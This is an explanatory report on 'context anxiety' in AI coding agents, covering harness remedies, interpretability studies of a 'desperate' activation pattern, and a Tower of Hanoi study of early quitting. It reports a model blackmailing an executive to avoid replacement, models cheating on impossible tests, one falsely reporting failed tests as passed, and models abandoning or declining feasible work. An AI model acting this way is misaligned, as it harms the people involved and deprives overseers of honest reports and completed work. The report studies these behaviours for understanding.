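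The explanation with the most evidence against it is that the model received the notices but ignored them. In the trial by Shao and colleagues, a true count improved models' estimates, and models without one erred in the opposite direction from Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 had ignored both the total and the updates, it would have had no obvious reason to behave differently under the beta. It might have used the total and ignored the updates, but that would not explain why its guesses were low.

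A third possibility is that the model kept a reserve. With 40,000 tokens remaining, it might set aside 15,000 for a last round of tests and a summary, and report that it had 25,000 to work with. There is some indirect support for this in the system card, which says Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to wrap up as the limit approached, and doing that well requires leaving some room. It also fits the remedy, since a reserve of 15,000 hardly matters when 840,000 appear to remain. But fischerafael describes the model as having a specific, incorrect number in mind, whereas a model that deliberately kept a reserve could still state the full remainder correctly if asked.

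The model may instead have judged the task too large for the tokens it had left. Igbinedion and colleagues give this kind of misjudgement as a partial cause of context anxiety, and the average from the payroll run shows how an agent could make it even with an accurate token count. The misjudgement would explain hurrying and unfinished work, but it would explain a wrong figure for the tokens left only if the model confused the number it had with the number it expected to have after the next few steps.

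There are also two more mundane explanations to check. If Devin's harness deleted old text, the last count of remaining tokens the model had seen would be too low until the next tool call updated it. The harness could also have miscounted while the model was right. When a developer uses prompt caching, the API splits the input count into three fields, and Anthropic notes that all three count toward the window. Suppose 120,000 of the payroll agent's 160,000 tokens came from the cache. A harness that read only the main field would record 40,000 tokens used and 160,000 free, so the model's correct answer of 40,000 remaining would look like a large underestimate. Nothing suggests that Cognition made this mistake.

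These explanations predict different errors, so a developer could tell them apart by asking the model how many tokens it has left at many points in a run and comparing each answer with the latest notice and the true count. A fixed reserve would put the answers below the notice by a constant amount. Answers that matched an outdated notice would become accurate again after the next tool call. If the model was ignoring the notices, its answers would drift with the length of the conversation and would not change when the stated total did. If the answers matched the notice every time, the error would be in the harness's count.

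## Context resets in Anthropic's long-running coding agent

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding agent. Its engineers divided long jobs into short sessions, each starting with an empty context window, whereas Cognition had made the window look larger. Anthropic later dropped these resets for Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, saying they were no longer necessary.

### A loop the model kept leaving

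Before the agent used context resets, the Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran ran Sonnet 4.5 in a simple loop that told it to keep going. In the Frontier Systems interview *Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic*, he recalls that the model kept finding ways to leave the loop. He then told it not to leave until it had said a particular phrase. The model replied that it could not in good faith say the phrase, and the loop ended, presumably because the program detected the phrase in the refusal. While Rajasekaran was on leave, his colleague Justin Young picked up the code and found that dividing the work and resetting the context kept the model on task.

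The transcripts gave Rajasekaran the impression that the model was uncomfortable going on for too long. It may have been reacting to the tokens it had used or to repeated instructions to continue. A reset removes both, because a fresh agent sees neither the long history nor the earlier rounds of the loop.

### The harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes the harness that used these resets. Anthropic compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Everything the next agent needs therefore has to be in the project's files.

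An initializer agent runs once, at the start. It writes a progress log, a script that launches the application, and a list of features expanded from the user's request, and it saves a first version in Git. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry gives the steps for checking the feature and starts out marked as failing. Every later session runs a coding agent, which makes some progress and leaves the code tidy enough for someone else to begin a new feature.

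*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describes the steps of a coding session. The agent reads the progress log, launches the application and runs a quick test to check that it still works. It picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing. The harness then starts another session with an empty context window, and repeats this until every feature passes.

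PyPI's *autonomous coding*, the page for a software package with the same two-agent pattern, lists coding sessions of 5 to 15 minutes and a default of 200 test cases. At one feature per session, a full run would take about 17 to 50 hours.

The harness also had to solve problems other than context anxiety. In the November post, Anthropic described two ways its agents failed. Some tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. This is nearly the opposite of context anxiety, since those agents took too little account of the limit. Others started later in the project, saw that much of the work existed and declared the job done. These agents began with an empty context window, so they could hardly have been reacting to a full one. The feature list and the rule of one feature at a time address both failures, so the harness could have improved results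 even if resets did nothing for context anxiety.

### One job with compaction and with resets

In a 2026 post by Rajasekaran, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone could not sustain good work on long tasks. It explained that compaction does not give the agent a "clean slate", so the anxiety can persist. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reports that compaction can itself make models cautious about the context limit, a claim Anthropic's post does not make.

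Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has to build a booking website for a village hall, with 40 features that each take 45,000 tokens of work. The context window holds 200,000 tokens, including 10,000 for the standing instructions. With compaction, the harness summarizes the history when usage reaches 165,000 tokens, reducing usage to 25,000. With resets, each session uses 15,000 tokens to read the files and test the application, then builds one feature and ends.

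| Feature | Highest usage with compaction | Highest usage with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,000 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| 3 | 145,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 165,000, then compacted to 25,000 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 95,000 | 70,000 |
| 6 | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| 7 | 165,000, then compacted to 25,000 | 70,000 |

If the model starts to hurry once usage passes 150,000 tokens, it hurries during features 4 and 7 with compaction but never with resets. With compaction, it may even declare the job finished at 155,000 tokens, before the harness has compacted anything. Resets may also have worked partly by making early stopping less harmful. If the agent stops early, the feature it was working on is still marked as failing, so the harness starts another session to finish it.

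The example also shows a gap in Anthropic's explanation. Just after a compaction, the agent has used 25,000 tokens and has 175,000 left, the same as an agent with a fresh window when it starts building. If Sonnet 4.5 was responding to the number of tokens left, or to an accurate countdown of them, it should have rushed no more in one case than in the other. Anthropic may mean only that the rushing returns each time the window fills up, as it does here at feature 7. But if the model kept rushing straight after a compaction, the cause was probably something in the summary. For example, a model that was already rushing might write in the summary that feature 4 is "nearly done, only polish left", and then act on that note after the compaction.

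A developer could separate these possibilities by compacting earlier, at 120,000 tokens in this example. The agent would still have a summary of its own work, but its context usage would never reach the point where it starts to hurry. If early compaction worked as well as a reset, the amount of context in use would be the likely cause. If the agent still hurried, the summary might be the cause instead. Anthropic does not report such a trial.

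Anthropic could also have compared context resets with compaction plus Cognition's remedy, which makes the context window appear larger to the model. If Sonnet 4.5 had no longer hurried with that combination, Anthropic could have done without the resets.

### What the resets cost

Anthropic says context resets complicate orchestration, use extra tokens and add delay. The orchestration software determines when a session is over, starts the next one and makes sure the files are in order. The files are important because they are the next agent's only record of the last one's work.

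In the village hall example, preparation takes 15,000 tokens in each of 40 sessions, or 600,000 in total, on top of 1.8 million for the features. With compaction, the harness would need about 12 summaries of 15,000 tokens each, or 180,000 in total. If launching and testing the application takes two minutes per session, the resets also add 80 minutes to the job.

Shorter histories offset some of this, because the agent resends less text with every tool call. In the example, the history averages about 47,500 tokens with resets and 95,000 with compaction. Anthropic gives no figures for the net cost of its resets.

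### Opus 4.5 and the end of the resets

Rajasekaran's 2026 post describes a new harness with three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the features one at a time, and an evaluator uses the running application and sends faulty work back. He built the first version with Opus 4.5 and left out the resets because the model had "largely removed that behavior on its own". The agents ran in one continuous session with automatic compaction. InfoQ described the new harness as using resets, but Rajasekaran said in the interview that there had been some miscommunication about this.

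Anthropic's other accounts are more definite. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when its engineers ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness as Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour was "gone" and the resets were "dead weight". Bhat and He (2026) add in *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* that the leftover resets slowed the agent and sometimes wrongly discarded cached context.

Prabaker and Wilson's talk conflicts with these accounts. They say the anxiety was present in Opus 4.5 and disappeared in Opus 4.6, the next version. The talk is probably mistaken, because Rajasekaran ran the experiments himself and places the change at Opus 4.5 in both his post and the interview. But a little of the behaviour may have remained in Opus 4.5, as the word "largely" allows, and the speakers may have been referring to that.

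None of these accounts gives a rate of early stopping for either model. The comparison in *Scaling Managed Agents* is also weak because an agent seldom gets near the end of its window in a harness that resets after each feature, so context anxiety would be hard to see in any model. Rajasekaran's continuous sessions are better evidence because the window could fill up, but they also had a planner and an evaluator. If Opus 4.5 had stopped early, the evaluator could have failed the feature and sent the agent back to work, and the final product might have looked much the same. Anthropic does not report running Sonnet 4.5 in the new harness without resets, a comparison that would show how much the model mattered.

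Better models still left work unfinished. In November, Anthropic wrote that even Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, fell short of a production-quality web application when given only a brief request. Opus 4.5, working alone on a program for making video games, produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. In a later version of the harness, Opus 4.6 built a music program whose record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. These gaps resemble the cut corners that Cognition saw, but nothing links them to a shortage of context. Counting missing features would therefore be a poor way to tell whether context anxiety had gone. A developer would have to read what the model wrote before it stopped.

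### Whether the notices changed along with the model

Sonnet 4.5 received automatic token-budget notices. If Opus 4.5 did not, Anthropic changed both the model and the notices when it switched from Sonnet to Opus, and the lack of notices could explain why Opus showed less context anxiety.

Anthropic's documentation mostly supports this possibility. A version of its guide to context windows from early 2026, when Opus 4.6 was its newest model, lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having context awareness. The same passage says that "Claude 4.5 models" receive the information. Taken literally, that includes Opus 4.5, but the wording may be left over from before that model existed. Later versions also leave Opus 4.5 off the list, although in October 2026 the only Opus models Anthropic explicitly excluded were 4.7 and later.

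Opus 4.5 most likely ran without the notices. Anthropic's longer list of models that receive them, from December 2025, includes Opus 4.5 and dates from close to the time of the experiments, but it is probably mistaken. Anthropic's guide from late November 2026 limits the notices to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it cannot settle what happened a year earlier because the list had changed in the meantime.

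If there was no countdown, that would fit Anthropic's later advice to hide token counts from Fable 5. Training could matter as well as the prompt. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to wrap up as the stated limit approached. If it trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way but not Opus 4.5, Sonnet would have learned the habit and Opus would not. Opus 4.5 was also a stronger model, so it may have been better at judging how much work was left. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

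A developer can test part of this without Anthropic's help by adding an imitation countdown to Opus 4.5's prompt and running the same long job with and without it. If the agent hurries only when it sees the countdown, the missing notices probably explain much of the improvement. If it hurries in neither case, the improvement more likely comes from the model itself, although an imitation would not test for behavior that depends on training with the real tags.

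Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 seem like natural models to test, because Anthropic's guide listed both as receiving notices until the autumn of 2026. Both are newer than Sonnet 4.5, so if they hurried, that would count against the idea that the problem disappears as models improve. If they didn't hurry, the result would be harder to interpret, because their stated budget was 1 million tokens. In a harness that compacts at 165,000, the countdown would never fall below 835,000, much like the situation Cognition created on purpose. A fair test would have to let these models run until the countdown was low.

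### Assumptions that go out of date

Anthropic concludes from the episode that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself, and that this assumption can go out of date when the model improves. The resets were based on the assumption that an agent would not work properly through a long session, and they only added overhead once that stopped being true.

To find out which parts of his harness had gone out of date, Rajasekaran first cut it back radically, but he could not match the original's performance or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, he stopped dividing the work into single features, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The evaluator was still worth using for work at the edge of what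 the model could do, but not for easier jobs.

Prabaker still sees a place for resets, and Wilson advises testing both fresh sessions and one long session on the job in question before choosing. Compaction relies on summaries, which lose detail and can drift from the facts. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the full record of a session outside the context window, where the harness can fetch any part of it again, so neither a summary nor a reset has to destroy information.

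The uncertainty about the notices limits how far developers can rely on this lesson. If the lack of a countdown kept Opus 4.5 from hurrying, the outdated assumption was about the model together with its prompt. A team that removes the resets and later adds its own token counter could then bring the hurrying back without changing the model.

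## What was measured inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tokens ran low

Cognition and Anthropic's harness engineers observed only Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, which they described as "anxiety". In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a study of the activity inside the same model. The company's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, includes a coding session in which a pattern linked to desperation became active as the model used up its token budget. This is a single example, and the summary gives no figures for it. Other experiments in the study tested whether the same pattern leads the model to take shortcuts.

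### How the researchers found a pattern for desperation

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers looked for the combination of activations that goes with each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. According to Barenholtz (2026) in *World Properties without World Models*, the model wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics and was barred from using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

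The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the calculation, which for "desperate" is

desperate vector = average activation over the desperate stories − average over the other stories.

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main ways activations vary across neutral dialogues, because those have little to do with emotion.

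Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If they average (5, 6) over the desperate stories and (2, 2) over the others, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8). To score a new passage with activations (4, 3), a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A passage with activations (1, 1) scores 1.4. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an explainer from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, compares the patterns to rulers.

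Researchers test whether the pattern affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. Adding two units of the direction moves (4, 3) to (5.2, 4.6) and raises the reading to 6.8, while subtracting it lowers the reading. If the model then behaves differently on the same task, the pattern has some causal influence.

The readings reflect more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking before asking for advice. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" reading went down. Anthropic reports no similar test for token budgets in its summary. Such a test would keep the wording of a notice fixed and lower the number of tokens remaining from, for example, 150,000 to 5,000.

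### The coding session

According to Anthropic's caption, the "desperate" vector became active late in a long coding session, when Claude noticed how quickly it was using up its tokens. The caption does not include the number of tokens used or left, the strength of the activation, or whether the model then hurried or left work unfinished. The session may therefore not be a case of context anxiety. If the budget really was nearly gone, recognizing the problem was appropriate.

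The activation also doesn't show that the model detected how many tokens were left. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly represent the emotional content relevant to the current text. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions. A sentence about running out of tokens might activate "desperate" in the same way as a sentence about a character running out of money.

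Barenholtz, a psychologist, tested how much word associations could explain results like these. He used another researcher's stories about twelve emotions, generated with Anthropic's prompt, but replaced the language model's activations with fixed word vectors, which record which words tend to occur together and don't change with context. By averaging the vectors in each story, he identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing. An activation in a coding session could therefore partly reflect the words that usually appear near words such as "limit" and "remaining". His method cannot explain the Tylenol result, where the wording hardly changed, or the effects of steering.

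Showing that a model tracks how much room is left in its context window would require reading a number of tokens from its activations. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple formula to predict, from the activations of small open models, how many more tokens a model would write before ending its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the formula was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. But the remaining length of an answer is closer to the tokens a task still needs than to the room left in the window.

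The same approach could look for an internal estimate of how many tokens remain. A researcher would train the formula on runs with accurate notices, then change the stated budget without changing the enforced limit. If the formula's prediction changed with the stated budget, the model would be representing the figure it had read.

### A false budget and a hidden limit

The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* looked for the effects of desperation in ordinary use, with 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5 on five kinds of task, mostly coding. In one condition, the prompt falsely stated that about 500 tokens remained for the response. The model's plans on the planning task became 35 percent shorter relative to its code, but all its answers across the five tasks were correct. In another condition, the blogger capped responses at 250 tokens without telling the model. It wrote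 at its usual length, and the cap cut off 82 percent of its answers.

The model adjusted to the stated budget but not to the hidden limit, as one would expect if it learns about limits only from its prompt. Its shorter planning was a mild form of hurrying and did no harm in this trial. But the stated budget was for one short response, and the effect could be different on a long job.

Nobody measured the "desperate" vector in these runs, so the blogger went beyond the evidence in concluding that pressure makes the model fail silently in 20 to 44 percent of runs and linking this to the vector. The highest failure rate came from the 250-token cap, which was hidden from the model, so the model had no reason to become desperate about it or to warn the user.

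After 15 scripted exchanges about coding, the model correctly wrote new code from a specification in only 10 percent of runs, and after 25 exchanges it never did. Yet 150,000 tokens of filler text did not reduce its accuracy, so the number of tokens in the window cannot fully explain the failures. In some of them, the model wrote its test cases as prose instead of runnable code, perhaps because it had picked up the style of the earlier exchanges.

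### Whether desperation leads to shortcuts

Anthropic's steering experiments are better evidence that the pattern affects behaviour, although none involved a shortage of tokens. In one, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The "desperate" reading spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and chose blackmail. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely behaves this way.

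A coding experiment bears more directly on cutting corners. The model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheat had passed the tests. In steering trials on similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the cheating rate from about 5 percent to nearly 70 percent, while strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it.

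When "desperate" was strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An agent low on tokens might also cut corners without mentioning any pressure, so searching its written reasoning for signs of worry could miss the problem.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open models that bears more directly on early stopping. They compared stories about everyday tasks going badly with stories about tasks going well, and called the resulting direction "task badness". They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and subtracted one direction at a time, each at the same strength.

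| Direction subtracted | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the task badness direction changed how long the model persisted. It still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but in the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When the researchers added the direction on a second task, the model abandoned honest attempts sooner. This resembles an agent cutting a job short, although here the model turned to cheating instead of wrapping up.

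These steering doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so natural variation in the pattern probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without steering. Results also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

Suppressing the pattern at twice the dose in the table stopped Qwen from cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. A similar intervention against context anxiety might make an agent overlook a real limit, so a fair trial would include some runs where the agent needs to save its work.

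### The case for and against calling it anxiety

Anthropic defends emotional vocabulary on practical grounds. It argues that calling a model "desperate" points to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour, and that people who refuse such terms may miss those effects. The vocabulary also led to the prediction that if desperation promotes cheating, calm should reduce it, and in the steering trials it did. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide some support too. They split task badness into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting only the emotional part reduced cheating to 33 percent, compared with 70 percent when they subtracted only the remainder.

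But this evidence points to "desperation", and "anxiety" may be the wrong emotion. Anthropic found that weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so nervousness may have been restraining the model. If the same is true of coding agents, a more nervous agent might take fewer shortcuts.

The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused Anthropic of equating human experience with technical functions. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. It does not claim that the model feels anything.

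Some researchers consider even that term too strong. The philosopher Williams points out that the model uses the same representations for its own replies, for the user and for characters in a story. An active "desperate" vector might therefore reflect a role the model is playing or a judgement about the situation. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that a real emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation for a sustained period. They think the study found that Claude represents emotion concepts, not that it has functional emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly distinguishes emotion concepts from "complete artificial emotions".

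In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the vectors may track situations, such as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from emotional stories would also represent them. Peiris cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, attempted a proof that could not succeed. The "desperate" reading fell once the model settled on a trivial approach, and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. This test is not decisive, since a person who wrongly believed a proof was correct would also feel relieved. Peiris's better evidence comes from experiments on destructive actions, in which steering with "paranoia", an emotion, had the same effect as steering with "perfectionist", a personality trait.

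Such states can also be described without emotional terms. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. Changing this direction alters the model's confidence and how often it backtracks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction in a similar way to this axis and found almost no overlap with their own, so the two may measure different things. They too reject the idea that task badness is a single emotion, and prefer to call it "a general interpretation of how progress is going".

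For an agent low on tokens, Peiris's account is at least as plausible as the emotional one, because a shrinking budget does reduce the agent's options. A calmer tone in the prompt might help if an emotion concept causes the hurrying, but if the model is responding to its situation, it needs information about whether the harness will compact the history. A developer could try each kind of message separately on the same long job.

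## The Tower of Hanoi study of models that give up early

The evidence from Cognition and Anthropic doesn't show how often models abandon work they had room to finish. Igbinedion and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to measure this with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. They asked six models to write out long solutions and counted how often a failed attempt included a remark that the answer would be too long. They judged whether a model had room by the output limit on a single response, not by the context window.

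### The puzzle, and an argument about it in 2025

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 4,095 for twelve. A short rule generates every move, so a model can give the correct method and still not write out the full solution.

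In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had already used the puzzle to test models that reason at length before answering. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response and found that accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their allowance was unused. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The team concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

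*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) suggests another explanation, that the models misjudged how much they could write. In one replication, a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen counted 10 tokens per move, so the list for 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens and fit within the limit, yet models failed well before that. Three months later, Cognition described a similar behavior as context anxiety. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

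Lawsen had not meant the comment entirely seriously. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later admitted that he had intended "obvious satire" (quoted in a thread by Kellogg, 2025). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an error-ridden joke and argued that Apple's result still stood. But Lawsen was right that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple's revised paper leaves them out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

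Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tried some of Apple's prompts on the model DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model wrote near the start of its reasoning that generating all 1,023 moves by hand was "impossible", then looked for a shortcut and failed. Even with fewer disks, it first wrote that the job would be tedious, then did it. Goedecke concluded that the models were refusing to try. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly interprets the drop in token use as a sign that the models implicitly recognized they could not finish.

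In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far from any limit. The models had therefore not reached a limit, though they could still have expected to. But a wrong move at that point is an error in carrying out the solution, and worry about length would explain it only if the model was taking a shortcut.

Later work also points to errors in execution. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy and compared two ways of splitting up this puzzle and a similar one with checkers. In the first, the model made as many moves as it thought it could, and a fresh prompt continued from there. In the second, which generally worked better, every move had its own prompt. If stopping too soon had been the only problem, the first method should have been enough. Small error rates also add up quickly. A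 model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right has a 77 percent chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake, but less than a 2 percent chance of completing 4,095.

### How the MIT study detected worry

Igbinedion and colleagues tested six models on puzzles with 2 to 8, 10 and 12 disks. There were 30 problems at each size, or 270 in all, which gave 1,620 runs, and 1,585 remained after API errors. The 30 problems at each size were probably one puzzle under different names, because the researchers used five sets of peg labels, such as A, B, C and X, Y, Z, and three pegs allow six choices of start and destination, which makes 30 combinations.

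The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a final answer with one move per line, in the form "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". The researchers instructed a second language model to read the reasoning and count every remark that the final answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out, but to ignore remarks that the puzzle was merely difficult. They attributed a failed run to context anxiety if the second model had counted any such remarks, and to a lack of capability otherwise.

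Models can make these remarks for different reasons. "This would exceed my output limit" expresses a belief about how much the model can write, which can be wrong. "Listing 1,023 moves would be impractical" may express only a preference for short answers, perhaps one learned in training. The judge counted both. It also was not asked to check whether the model then abandoned the task, so a model that complained about the length, wrote out every move and made one mistake could count as an anxious failure.

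To check the judge, three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning. Their consensus agreed with a panel of six judge models at a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.48, so the category itself is vague. The panel flagged worry in 21 percent of the samples that people considered free of it and missed it in 20 percent of the samples where people found it.

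That false-alarm rate can't apply evenly to all the models, because the study flagged only 5 percent of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms may be more common with some models or on harder puzzles, which would distort comparisons between them. The paper's main text also describes a panel of judges, but according to an appendix, a single judge produced the main results and the panel was a later check. The researchers report that their conclusions hold whether they combine the panel's votes by mean or median. This is a weak test, because with six yes-or-no votes the two methods can differ only in a three-three tie.

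### Which models gave up

The models differed widely in how many of their failures came with a worry about length.

| Model | Output limit in tokens | Correct at 8 disks | Correct at 12 disks | Failures attributed to anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 41% | 0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 29% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 34% | 0% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 61% | 4% | 19.7% |
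| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 55% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 22% | 0% | 5.1% |

Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 declined nearly all of the hardest problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy at eight disks and the lowest share of anxious failures, so a model can do badly on the puzzle without calling it too long.

Sonnet 4.5, the model that the term "context anxiety" was coined to describe, ranks second from the bottom. It could have had the behaviour Cognition described without showing it in this study, because the conditions were so different. Devin worked through long jobs with tools while its context window filled up. In this study, the model wrote one response in a nearly empty window, and because it made no tool calls, it received no running notices of the tokens remaining.

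### Whether the answers would have fit

The study depends on the claim that the models had enough tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues write that every problem was well within the output limits, but their figures contradict this for the two Claude models. They estimate that each move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizer and about 13 with the others. Multiplying the tokens per move by the number of moves gives the length of the final answer.

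| Disks | Moves | Tokens for a Claude model | Tokens for the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 775 | 403 |
| 7 | 127 | 3,175 | 1,651 |
| 8 | 255 | 6,375 | 3,315 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 25,575 | 13,299 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 102,375 | 53,235 |

A Claude model needs about 102,000 tokens to solve the twelve-disk puzzle but can write at most 64,000. A model that said the solution was too long was therefore right, and its objection is not context anxiety under this report's working definition.

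The other models could fit a twelve-disk answer, but some only barely. The prompt asks for reasoning first, which counts toward the same token limit. Allowing for the answer, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have under 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, and Gemini about 12,000. Writing the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer would take over 106,000 tokens, which only o4-mini could fit.

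The finding for Sonnet 3.7 is weaker without the twelve-disk puzzles, but it still holds. The model's published accuracies imply about 86 failures, 30 of them at twelve disks. The study attributes 73.4 percent of the failures, or about 63, to anxiety. Even if those 63 included all 30 twelve-disk failures, anxiety would still account for 33 of the remaining 56, or 59 percent. At eight disks, the answer takes only a tenth of the model's limit, so a worry about running out of room there was unfounded.

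Sonnet 4.5's accuracies imply about 75 failures, so the 10.7 percent in which it gave up amount to only eight. All eight could have come at twelve disks, where the answer didn't fit. If the figure of 25 tokens per move is right, it is more striking that Sonnet 4.5 so seldom objected to a task it could not finish. It may have been relying on the total in Anthropic's automatic notices, normally 200,000 tokens, which would easily cover the answer. It is unclear from the paper whether the model received these notices.

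The reported 2 percent success rate for Sonnet 4.5 at twelve disks is hard to reconcile with the token limit or the number of problems. To fit 4,095 moves into 64,000 tokens, the model would have to average under 16 tokens a move, even with no reasoning. The estimate of 25 tokens a move may be too high, or the model may have found a more compact way to write the moves that the grader accepted. But 2 percent is also impossible with 30 problems, since one success would be 3.3 percent, and the 4 percent for o4-mini is impossible for the same reason. The accuracy table may come from a larger set of runs than the paper describes, which would also make the counts of 86 and 75 failures approximate.

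### Estimates made after the answer

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the task needs. They measured this with a ratio:

token ratio = tokens the model estimates ÷ tokens actually used.

To limit the influence of outliers, the researchers replaced the most extreme 1 percent of ratios at each end with the nearest remaining value. On average, the models overestimated answer length by about 24 percent in runs with context anxiety and underestimated it by 19 percent in other runs. For an eight-disk solution, which takes 3,315 tokens, those errors would mean estimates of about 4,110 and 2,690 tokens.

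The error fits Cognition's report that Sonnet 4.5 underestimates how many tokens it has left. If Devin had used 150,000 of 200,000 tokens and the model overestimated its use by 24 percent, at 186,000, it would estimate that it had 14,000 left instead of 50,000. But nobody has shown that an error in judging one short answer carries over to a long agent session.

A more serious difficulty is that the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had finished, when they showed it the answer and asked how many tokens it contained. The estimate can't have caused a decision the model had already made, and it may differ from what the model expected beforehand. If the model stopped early, it was estimating the length of its partial answer, not the full solution.

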